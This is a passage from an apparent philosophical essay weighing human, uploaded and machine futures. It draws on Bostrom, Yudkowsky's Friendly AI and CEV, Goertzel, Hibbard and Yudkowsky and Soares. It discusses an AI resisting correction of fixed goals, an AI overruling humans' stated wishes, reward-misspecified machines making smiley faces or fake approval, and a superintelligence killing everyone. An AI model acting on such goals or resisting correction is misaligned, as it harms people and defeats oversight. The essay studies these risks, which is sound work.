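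He nevertheless didn't want anyone to remove qualia hastily. Empathy depends on using our own feelings to understand other people's, so a human without qualia would lose empathy and could only calculate what others felt. He thought this was a huge problem for morality. He also took comfort in the "massive, possibly indefinite" room for improving minds that keep their subjectivity.

Sebastian Hagen was less worried. He thought that turning himself into an All-Work-And-No-Fun mind might be one of the first things he did after uploading, and he didn't see why humor, love and the rest were relevant to the value of human life. Wilson asked what else human life consisted of. He thought Hagen might mean either that he would stop wanting leisure, which would only change his goals, or that he would give up subjectivity, which would change how he thought. Hagen's apparent willingness to give up subjectivity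 appalled Wilson.

Hagen wanted whatever had "objective moral relevance", and until he knew what that was, he aimed to apply more intelligence to finding out. If nothing had it, his actions wouldn't matter anyway, so he could ignore that possibility. Yudkowsky had made almost exactly the same argument in 1998 but had abandoned it by then. Wilson replied that other minds would probably regard such an agent as "a time bomb".

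Hagen also asked why the slight loss of efficiency in Bostrom's argument should matter if two civilizations are unlikely to become superintelligent at about the same time. The older civilization would have an enormous head start whether or not it spent time on dancing. Wilson agreed, but said the real danger was competition inside a single civilization. He asked "what's the hurry?" if that problem could be solved, since being less efficient would then only mean that things took longer.

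Peter McCluskey wondered why anyone should be upset if fully informed people chose this path. Wilson answered that the change might destroy something they would have considered important, in a way they couldn't foresee and their later selves wouldn't report. This seems right. An upload without experience might keep saying it felt fine, because the parts that produced its speech would still work. Wilson wanted everyone affected to understand and approve the consequences before minds of this kind could make a fundamental claim on resources.

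### How many lives the future could hold

The size of the future makes choosing a measure more urgent. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives we lose by colonizing space later instead of sooner. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed that it has 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. So:

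10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second for each mind = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second, rounded up generously. For readers who doubted that computers could be people, Bostrom supposed instead that each star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay would mean over 10¹³ fewer lives.

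Bostrom argued that utilitarians who want to maximize the total amount of well-being should put safety far ahead of speed in colonizing space. Galaxies last for billions of years, so adding one percentage point to the probability that we colonize them at all is worth more than avoiding a delay of 10 million years, which is one percent of a billion years.

The estimates have the uncomfortable implication that our deaths would hardly matter if happy machines came afterwards. Bostrom called all these lives human, but insisting on flesh and blood would reduce the number of possible lives from 10³⁸ to 10²³, a quadrillionth as many. The lives would count even if they were nothing like ours, as long as they were worth living. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. A civilization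 of 10³⁸ happy machines would live through that many years in far less than a trillionth of a second.

But Bostrom's insurance argument for sparing humans works on this scale too, since leaving us the whole solar system would use only one of 10¹³ stars.

Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" utilitarian, who cares about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and doesn't see it as a loss if a possible person never exists. For this utilitarian, extinction is terrible because it harms existing people, and is comparable to great tragedies such as poverty and disease. The loss would be far greater if some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the colonized galaxies, and Bostrom thought the chance of that was at least 1%. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should balance safety against speed, since people who die of old age before colonization will miss its benefits.

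His conclusion about total well-being holds even if welfare includes relationships, noble character or beauty as well as pleasure, as long as twice as many good lives are roughly twice as good and later lives count about as much as earlier ones. Peter (2007), in a blog post also titled *Astronomical Waste*, thinks it holds under most reasonable ethical systems that aren't wholly selfish or "very parochial". He summarizes our first priority as preventing the extinction of "intelligent life". Peter doesn't mention the human species, and someone who defends the species for its own sake might well count as parochial.

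### Why existential risk isn't defined by species

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided such disasters into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises, but it achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization gradually loses the things we value.

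By this definition, future A is a disaster if it lasts forever. It counts as a crunch even though humans stay in control, nobody dies early, and people may enjoy a golden age. A defender of human primacy could reasonably answer that Bostrom has assumed the transhumanist conclusion, because only someone who already thinks posthuman lives are better would put a permanent, contented human world in the same category as extinction.

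Bostrom explained this wording in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He wrote that there is no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have children with us, this needn't be a catastrophe, and preventing all such changes forever might be one. This is hard to dispute, since the ability to have children together hardly ever matters to people when they choose friends.

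The 2002 definition fits machines less well. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* points out that Bostrom also described an existential risk as one where "humankind as a whole is imperiled", which sounds like a claim about our species. The difference between humankind and Earth-originating intelligent life matters when an intelligence from Earth is what kills us. Bostrom's list of bangs includes a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. Humans would be extinct, but an intelligence from Earth would survive, so the first half of the definition, read literally, doesn't cover this case. We can call it a disaster only if we judge that the machine has wasted the potential of intelligent life, and that judgment again requires a measure of value.

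Bostrom noted in his account of shrieks that we can't identify them without knowing what is desirable. He also left open whether a desirable future must contain many of the people now alive. If it must, even a smooth transition to posthumanity in 80 years would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died first.

### The measures applied to the four futures

| Measure | A: modest human world | B: universal uploading | C: flourishing alien machines | D: machines without experience |
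|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | Good, on a small scale | Very good if uploads are conscious and happy | Very good if flourishing includes pleasure | Worthless |
| Achievement and complexity | Poor, because progress has stopped | Very good | Very good | Very good |
| Satisfied desires | Good for people who are content with it | Good if people want to upload | Good for the machines, terrible for people who wanted to live | Terrible for people who wanted to live, and nobody else benefits |
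| Love, art, curiosity and similar goods | Good, on a small scale | Good if posthumans keep them | Uncertain, because alien minds might have none | Nobody is there to enjoy them |

D is attractive only if we judge it by achievement, which is a good reason not to judge futures by achievement alone. We admire a cathedral partly because of what it meant to the people who built it and those who worship there. It would be strange to give up our lives for a galaxy full of cathedrals that no one had ever wanted or seen. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a future like D as an existential catastrophe, one that would be wealthy and capable but "in a relevant sense uninhabited".

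Future B does well by every measure if certain conditions hold, and people could partly secure those conditions in advance. A is the safe choice, and how much better B looks depends on how much we care about scale and progress. The rankings of C vary most from one measure to another. Someone who counts only pleasure might rank it equal to B, while someone who uses the list of goods would first need to know what the machines are like. In 2013 Bostrom acknowledged that a future might contain vast numbers of very happy minds but lack "some other crucial ingredient". If these machines spent eternity contentedly comparing shades of grey, many people would think, without any prejudice against machines, that something had gone badly wrong.

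The table also leaves out how each future came about. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom imagined that someone instantly and painlessly kills all six billion people and replaces them with six billion very similar ones. The species, the population and the quality of life stay the same, so someone who judges only by total well-being would see no loss. Bostrom thought we ought to resist strongly, because six billion people would die against their will: "Human beings are not disposable." His objection can't be speciesist, since the replacements are human too. It applies equally to replacement by machines, unless the machines' lives are so much better that they justify the killing. It would also apply if humans killed six billion conscious machines.

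Bostrom allowed that we might prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile than those of the humans who would otherwise exist. So his objection to C is strongest if the machines kill us, and much weaker if the last humans die peacefully after choosing to have mechanical heirs.

Robert Adams, a philosopher whom Bostrom quotes in the 2013 paper, had a reason to regret even the peaceful version. He regarded humanity's future as a vast network of projects, including the search for knowledge, artistic traditions and the hope for a more just society. The shape of that history matters as well as how happy people are at each moment, as it does in a single person's life. If alien machines ignored everything we had begun, the projects would end with us. Adams thought that beings from another planet who understood these projects would owe them respect too, so his view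 wasn't just loyalty to humanity. But it doesn't require human rule, or even human bodies, and machines that continued our projects could satisfy it.

### Whether anyone would be there

C and D could look identical from outside. In both, machines build, trade and explore, and they might also talk about their feelings, since a machine trained on our books could do that without having any. If the machines in C turn out to have no experience, C would be rated differently on every measure in the table except achievement.

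Members of the Extropians list discussed the problem in a June 1999 thread called "Fractal Tardis Brains". One participant distinguished consciousness from intelligence, which is purely a matter of processing information. The chess computer Deep Blue had plenty of narrow intelligence but, as far as anyone knew, no consciousness. James Rogers thought qualia arose at the same primitive level as emotion and intelligence. Eugene Leitl called using such terms to explain intelligence "a definite dead end", and another member found human qualia uninteresting, considering them a side effect of how we recognize patterns. If they are, a machine that recognized patterns as we do would presumably have them too, and D would be harder to create by accident than Bostrom feared.

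Recent work hasn't settled whether AI can be conscious. In 2025 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a method for checking AI systems against indicators drawn from scientific theories of consciousness, which helps only as far as those theories are right. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued the same year that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so greater intelligence wouldn't produce it. The philosopher Tom McClelland thought we can't tell whether an AI is conscious and may not be able to for a very long time.

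If Seth is right, B is as empty as D, because the uploads would be no more alive than any other program. But there is more doubt about C than about B. An upload copies the organization of a brain that we know to be conscious, so the main worry is whether the material matters. With an alien machine, we would also have to ask whether it was organized in a way that makes consciousness possible.

Suppose that C is worth 1,000, A 100 and D nothing. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the wrong of killing anyone. Replacing A with the machines then makes sense if the chance that they are conscious is above 10%. With Bostrom's figures for the supercluster, the required chance could fall to one in 10¹⁵, and we would have to risk everyone's life on an almost baseless hope. But his arithmetic also supports doing more research first. If a century of research made the successors one percentage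 point more likely to be conscious, the gain would be about 100,000 times the loss from the delay. And if McClelland is right that the research might never succeed, that is another reason to keep humans alive, since they are among the few beings whose consciousness hardly anybody doubts.

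## Human-derived goals without human rule

Somebody has to turn any measure of a good future into goals for a machine. Yudkowsky no longer expected a superintelligence to find the right goals by itself, and from 2001 he tried to work out how an AI could get them from human minds. On SL4 this became the position that others had to answer. It didn't require humans to stay in charge or the machine to care only about humans.

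Yudkowsky felt strongly that humans weren't the only ones who mattered. In December 2001, some of the discussion on the Extropians list was so xenophobic that he thought of leaving. In *One humanity, all in the same boat*, Yudkowsky (2001) told newer members that he had grown up on science fiction that preached tolerance of any sentient creature, whether it had hands or tentacles. In those books, a good person fought on the side of right, "even against their own species". He thought that if people could learn to see uploads, AIs and augmented humans as being on their side, they would have to accept that all humans were too.

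He added that an American programmer's happiness shouldn't count for more than an Indian programmer's, because both are "evolved biological organisms". That reason doesn't cover AIs, so he needed a broader one to include them, such as that they could be happy too. But the post is about whose lives matter, and agreeing with all of it doesn't settle where an AI should get its goals.

### Learning the causes of moral judgements

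Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, assumed that programmers would make mistakes. Ideally, he wanted an AI that would do the friendly thing even if every one of them was wrong about what it was. He compared three things an AI could aim at:

- Whatever its memory lists under "Friendliness". It could then succeed by replacing the list with something easier.
- A fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. It would then resist anyone who tried to correct the description, because a corrected AI would no longer aim at the original one.
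- Something outside its own mind, with the description as its best guess about what that is. It would then have a reason to listen to corrections.

Yudkowsky chose the last of these, so that the AI would treat what its programmers say as evidence. In his example, the AI starts out 90% sure that an action is friendly, and the programmers rarely mislabel anything. Out of 100,000 imaginary cases, they correctly call the action unfriendly in 9,000 and wrongly call it unfriendly in only 9. If the AI hears that the action is unfriendly, it should therefore become 99.9% sure of this (9,000 ÷ 9,009). Because programmers are more likely to speak up about unfriendly actions, their silence raises the chance that the action is friendly to about 95%.

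Such an AI also has a reason to stay in touch with its programmers. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that both are true is only 81%, and the AI could improve it by learning more from the programmers. But this reason lasts only as long as the AI thinks it has something to learn, so an AI that had become almost certain of a wrong description would have little reason to consult the people who could correct it.

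Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to learn the causes of people's moral judgements, which he called "shapers". If someone proposed that requests from people whose surnames start with P should count for half as much, you would ask why. You would probably reject the answer "I'll be unhappy otherwise", because you believe in treating people as equals. The AI would need to learn that belief, not just your verdict about P, to work out what you would say about surnames starting with Q or about the colour of someone's skin.

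Knowing the causes would also let the AI correct its makers. Suppose a programmer says it is fine to boil lobsters alive. The AI finds that she thinks it wrong to cause needless pain but believes that lobsters feel none. If the evidence shows that they do, the AI corrects her belief and concludes from her own principle that boiling them alive is wrong. Yudkowsky thought that an AI might eventually progress from human altruism to "the normative altruism of minds in general".

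When programmers feel that something is wrong but can't fully explain why, they can mark that judgement as an "anchor". If the reason they gave turns out to be fallacious, the AI keeps the judgement for the time being and looks for a better reason behind it, by asking questions or, if it has become superintelligent, perhaps by scanning the programmers' brains.

Hatred and tribal loyalty also cause moral judgements, so the AI has to know which causes to keep. Yudkowsky proposed using the whole of a morality to judge its parts. Someone who values fairness can notice their dislike of foreigners and discount it. But a bigot could use the same method to discount their sense of fairness. Yudkowsky recognized that the AI had to start out in favour of altruism and against rationalization, and thought it shouldn't matter where that starting point came from. He expected AIs built by two different programmers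 to differ much less in philosophy than the programmers themselves, because people who have to justify themselves appeal to principles that their audience shares. But the audience has always been human, so those shared principles could easily include one that favours humans over everyone else.

Yudkowsky's last safeguard was the rule that "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." An AI might decide that human morality is rotten and that it should find its own purpose, but if human thinking was that bad, this conclusion would be suspect too, because humans built the AI. He admitted that the rule was probably flawed, because if we trace the causes of any belief back far enough, we reach natural selection and then clouds of gas, which can't be valid or invalid.

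In June 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard piece of mathematics. But his next proposal kept the idea that what people say they want is only evidence of what an AI should do.

### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his example, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what a person wants in this sense, rather than what they ask for.

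Each condition deals with a different problem. Knowing more corrects Fred's belief about the diamond. Thinking faster gives him the better plan he would have found with another week to think. Being more the person he wishes he were matters when he disapproves of his own desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition. Growing up together adds people's influence on one another, since nobody works out their values alone.

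Yudkowsky gave everyone then alive a say, with no extra weight for the programmers. Wishes would count by how strong and settled they were, as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might block a weak, confused wish of 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, especially if the agreement came from versions of us so advanced that we couldn't follow their reasons. For example, if those versions would value cheesecake enormously, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity turned out not to want anything coherent, the AI should shut down safely.

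Within two days he had doubts about these rules, because a machine that had to compromise about everything might never find enough agreement to replace bad rules with better ones. He came to see the extrapolation as only a first step, used to work out what humanity would want in its place. That might be a legislature, a constitution, or no superintelligence at all.

Yudkowsky had some hope that people's wishes would agree, because hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi loved everyone, so his wishes add to those of anyone like him. This is less reassuring when everybody bears ill will toward, or is indifferent to, the same beings. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20% of people might turn out to be nice. The other 80% might then allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent sentient beings and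 torture them, since this wouldn't harm any of the selfish voters. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out in advance.

Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's questioners, said this made him very uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. As a safeguard he suggested a "Last Judge", a human who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not change it, so the tortured beings would depend on that one person's willingness to object.

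Yudkowsky worried that SL4 members would now spend all their time guessing what humanity would want, so he required them to donate $10 to the Singularity Institute to argue about it for 48 hours, or $1,000 to argue until the Singularity. They could still point out problems for free.

### Whether this leaves humans in charge

Samantha Atkins objected that such an AI would be an alien gift, fixing what humanity couldn't, and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky answered that the programmers and donors were human, so humanity would in a sense be solving its own problems. He added that the AI would give people breathing space to grow up.

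One of his stated aims was to "Keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny." As people became wiser, their decisions would come closer to what the AI predicted they would want, and eventually they could vote instead. Until then, the AI could overrule what everyone alive said they wanted and follow what it predicted an improved humanity would want.

We accept something similar when doctors treat an unconscious patient as the patient would have wished, but an unconscious patient isn't protesting. Yudkowsky thought that between humans a protest should be decisive. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes. His reason was that humans are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling in other people's lives, and he thought powerful machines needed different precautions. That is reasonable if the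 machine works as intended, but the people it overruled would have trouble telling whether it did.

The plan doesn't guarantee human survival either. Yudkowsky expected something about the future to horrify us, as the twentieth century would have horrified people in the eighteenth. He gave the example that everyone might have to upload "whether they like it or not". If our wiser selves wanted humanity to be replaced by something better, the AI would presumably arrange it, unless the Last Judge vetoed it. So an opponent of human primacy who is confident of being right has little reason to reject the plan, since they should expect people who knew more to agree with them.

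### Why only humans get a say at first

Yudkowsky asked himself what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither he nor they would listen if told to favour the other's side, whether America or Islam. But each could sensibly advise the other not to trust its present opinions and to include the whole world. Following that advice would also give people less reason to fight over who writes the program.

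The same test seems to apply beyond humans. If aliens were building a superintelligence that would affect the Earth, we would advise them to include us. We wouldn't be satisfied if they said they'd start with their own species and let its wishes decide about ours. Yet Yudkowsky proposed the same arrangement for chimpanzees. The AI would start with the humans alive today, who could choose "whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees on the next round".

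There are practical reasons for starting with humans. It is hard to say what an ant would want if it knew more and thought faster, and ants outnumber people by more than a million to one. People who have the vote also sometimes extend it to those who don't, as Swiss men did for women in federal elections in 1971. But Swiss men had refused in 1959, and Swiss women, unlike animals, could argue with them. Extrapolating human values might speed up this kind of change, and Yudkowsky listed keeping chimpanzees in cages among the practices that we might one day recognize as crimes. Still, a creature that humans would never come to care about, however much they learned, would get no protection.

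### Goertzel's more abstract values

Goertzel (2002) also wanted AIs to value humans, and worried that a superintelligence might feel about us as most of us feel about cows and sheep. But he thought it was a mistake to make "Be good to humans" an AI's highest goal. According to his theory of how minds work, complex minds naturally put their most abstract ideas at the top. An AI that kept rewriting itself would drift towards this arrangement, so a goal as specific as being good to humans wouldn't stay at the top for long.

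He proposed building in abstract values instead, such as creating new patterns, keeping them diverse and preserving old ones that had been useful. Human teachers would then train the AI to value life and happiness, and it could learn to be good to humans as an application of those values. He thought Yudkowsky's AI was extremely likely to lose its friendliness, but admitted that nobody had the science to calculate the probability.

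*Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, February 2004) proposed three values: happiness, growth and choice. Goertzel feared that an AI maximizing happiness alone might produce a "universal orgasm" that left no minds of the kind we know. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But he thought happiness and growth together probably wouldn't preserve humanity, since we are far from maximally happy and "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added choice and called the combination Voluntary Joyous Growth.

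Human survival matters because people choose to live, but it isn't one of the three values, so the AI has to weigh that choice against everything else. Suppose the matter that humans use would produce 10 units each of happiness and growth if they kept it, and 100 of each if machines took it over, and that respecting the humans' refusal is worth 100 units of choice. With equal weights, sparing the humans scores 120 and replacing them scores 200. In this example, the AI would spare the humans only if it weighted choice more than 1.8 times as heavily as each of the other values.

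Goertzel considered giving choice priority, which would protect humans better, but he disliked that minds could then waste eternity playing video games alone. He also described "Human Preservationism", which would force people to remain human even if they all wanted to change, and said he knew of no serious transhumanist who believed in it. After reading a draft, Philip Sutton suggested valuing what already exists. Goertzel called this value "Nostalgia" and said it wasn't all that important to him.

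Other SL4 members also resisted putting humans at the centre. Goertzel cites Metaqualia as someone less concerned with the future of human life. He also reports Jef Albright's argument that growth fits in with the universe because the universe grows. Goertzel thought that Friendly AI, by contrast, went against a universal pattern in which the old gives way to the new. He saw beauty in a species that recognized its time had come and ended itself gracefully, though he said he was being intentionally outrageous and would never act against his own species. But nobody thinks we should help stars burn out just because that is how the universe works, so fitting in with the universe doesn't make something good.

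Goertzel's doubt about whether human-specific goals would last is more serious. But Bostrom argued that a mind normally has a reason to keep its goals, and this applies even to a goal like counting grains of sand, so being specific isn't enough to make a goal unstable. A complicated goal might be unstable, since a mind could damage it while rewriting itself and not notice. However, an abstract goal might survive in a form that we would hate. For example, an AI could remain devoted to growth while filling the galaxy with intricate patterns and no minds. Without tests, Goertzel's doubt was only a hunch, and he wanted to test it on simple AIs that could modify themselves.

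He also doubted that human ideals were good enough to pass on. Yudkowsky had written that being "humane", or what we as humans wish we were, was more important than being human. Goertzel pointed out that most people believe in God and think they should, and he didn't want an AI to inherit this. If the AI asked instead what wiser people would wish, somebody would have to decide what counts as wiser. (Yudkowsky had told him that an earlier draft didn't do his theory justice, so Goertzel directed these criticisms at a similar theory that he called "Humane AI".)

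Yudkowsky's essay three months later suggests answers to both points. If there is no God, people who knew more would presumably stop believing in one. The AI also doesn't need to start with a standard of wisdom, because it can first work out which standard we would choose if we knew more and thought faster, and then what we would all choose once we were wiser by that standard. This avoids the circularity, although knowing more and thinking faster won't necessarily make anyone kinder.

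Goertzel noticed that his values of happiness, progress and individual choice suit modern Americans better than most other people. His values therefore also come from human minds, and arguably from fewer people than Yudkowsky wanted to consult.

### A machine rewarded for human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that superintelligent machines should value human happiness, which they would recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. In a draft book chapter in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if it had enough power, would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told the story of a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days. (The story may be a legend.)

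Hibbard (2006) replied on SL4 on 5 June that he had never suggested using neural networks like the Army's. He added that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than we do, so smiley faces wouldn't fool it. He had also changed his proposal in 2004. In the new design, one part of the machine would keep learning to recognize humans and their happiness, guided by the agreement of those it already recognized as human. Another part would learn how to make them happy.

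A week later Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart isn't the same as classifying them as we would. Suppose we train an AI on three pictures of smiling people, which we label good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, which we label bad. It may learn that smiling people are good, or that anything shaped like a smile is good. Both rules fit all the examples. If it is later shown a smiley face, it can tell the face from a person, but its rule may still classify the face as good. Greater intelligence won't help, because nothing in the pictures shows which rule we had in mind.

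Hibbard claimed that only a stupid machine would make the mistake, but Yudkowsky thought the new design had the same problem. The machine might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and treat the chirps as human agreement. The design could even make the error harder to correct, because any speakers the machine counted as human would help confirm its opinion of who is human.

Hibbard proposed other refinements, such as having the machine count dead people as maximally unhappy so that it had no reason to kill unhappy ones. But this would give it a reason to keep a dying patient alive in agony, even if the patient's unhappiness was only slightly below the maximum. Yudkowsky compared such refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

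An AI that had learned from millions of examples would eliminate many more wrong rules than one that had seen three smiles. But it would still have to apply its rule to things it had never seen, and a superintelligence could create many such things.

Hibbard's goal was entirely about humans, but if Yudkowsky was right, pursuing it could lead to a galaxy full of smiley faces and no humans. Nobody else would gain from this, because smiley faces can't enjoy anything and the machine would have used up the resources that animals or aliens needed to live. Someone who doesn't mind whether the future belongs to humans has just as much reason to avoid this outcome.

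### Whether the values have to be human

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky explained why he expected short lists of moral principles to fail. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and an AI that learned only ten of them would ignore the rest. It might, for instance, keep us safe but take away our liberty. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he argued that leaving out even one value could ruin the future. He imagined a mind that had almost all our values but did not dislike boredom. Such a mind might find a single excellent experience and repeat it forever. He concluded that unless the future inherited human values in detail, it would contain almost nothing of worth.

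Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extend this argument to people who care about every kind of mind. They quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would really be so bad if AIs killed us all, and thought it arrogant to want our own form to last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they too care about minds that are nothing like ours, and that this is a reason not to let an arbitrary superintelligence take over. Their argument is roughly this:

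1. A superintelligence would shape its region of the universe according to its goals.
2. Very few possible goals would lead it to create or tolerate flourishing minds of any kind.
3. Some human values do include caring about such minds.
4. So anyone who cares about all minds should want the future to start from human values and not from arbitrary ones.

Soares illustrates the second premise with a parable. An engineer who values complexity is pleased to hear that an AI's goals will probably be complex. The AI kills everyone on Earth and the children of young alien civilizations, then fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex and no two are alike, but nobody watches them. The parable is a strong reply to anyone who would judge the future by the growth of patterns alone.

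Even someone who has no preference for humans has a strong reason to prefer a superintelligence with human-derived goals to one with arbitrary goals. Suppose the one with arbitrary goals had one chance in a million of producing a future full of flourishing minds, and the one with human-derived goals had one chance in a hundred. The second would be 10,000 times as likely to produce what an impartial person wants.

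Real AIs may not have arbitrary goals, since they learn from human writing and could pick up some of our concern for others. This would make disaster less likely than the parable suggests, but it hardly helps Sutton's argument, since the AI would be more promising because of what it had learned from humans.

People could choose good goals without copying human ones in detail. The 2009 essay denies this, but whether a missing value would ruin the future depends on which value it is and how we judge the future.

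| What the machine aims at | What it might produce | How good that would be |
|---|---|---|
| Things shaped like smiles | Molecular smiley faces | Worthless on any measure that counts minds |
| Human pleasures, without a dislike of boredom | One excellent experience, endlessly repeated | Very good if only pleasure counts, otherwise poor |
| Happiness and growth, without choice | Joyful machines in place of humans | Good for the machines, terrible for people who wanted to live |
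| The flourishing of every kind of mind, without specifically human tastes | Many strange civilizations, perhaps including ours | Good on most measures |

The last future could lack our jokes, music and fondness for children and still be wonderful for those who lived in it. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome it, since they hope for a future full of alien civilizations and call it dystopian to lock everyone into twenty-first-century human values forever. So their argument shows that a machine needs *some* good values and won't acquire them merely by being clever, but not that those values must match human ones in every detail.

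Humans might still have to supply an AI's values. A machine can't pursue "flourishing" until someone explains what the word covers, and Hibbard's smiles example shows how badly an explanation can go wrong. Goertzel accepted much of this. He thought an AI would have to learn about life and happiness from human teachers, and that even joy, growth and choice would at first rest on human ideas. But supplying the values doesn't give humans a right to rule, just as teaching us geometry didn't give the Greeks or their descendants a right to rule us.

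Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone is ready to make the choice yet. They want humanity to build a superintelligence someday, but to back off until it has learned much more. In the meantime humans would have to stay in control, if only to stop one another from building it too soon. Even Sutton could accept this defence of human primacy, which applies only until people know how to hand over the future safely.
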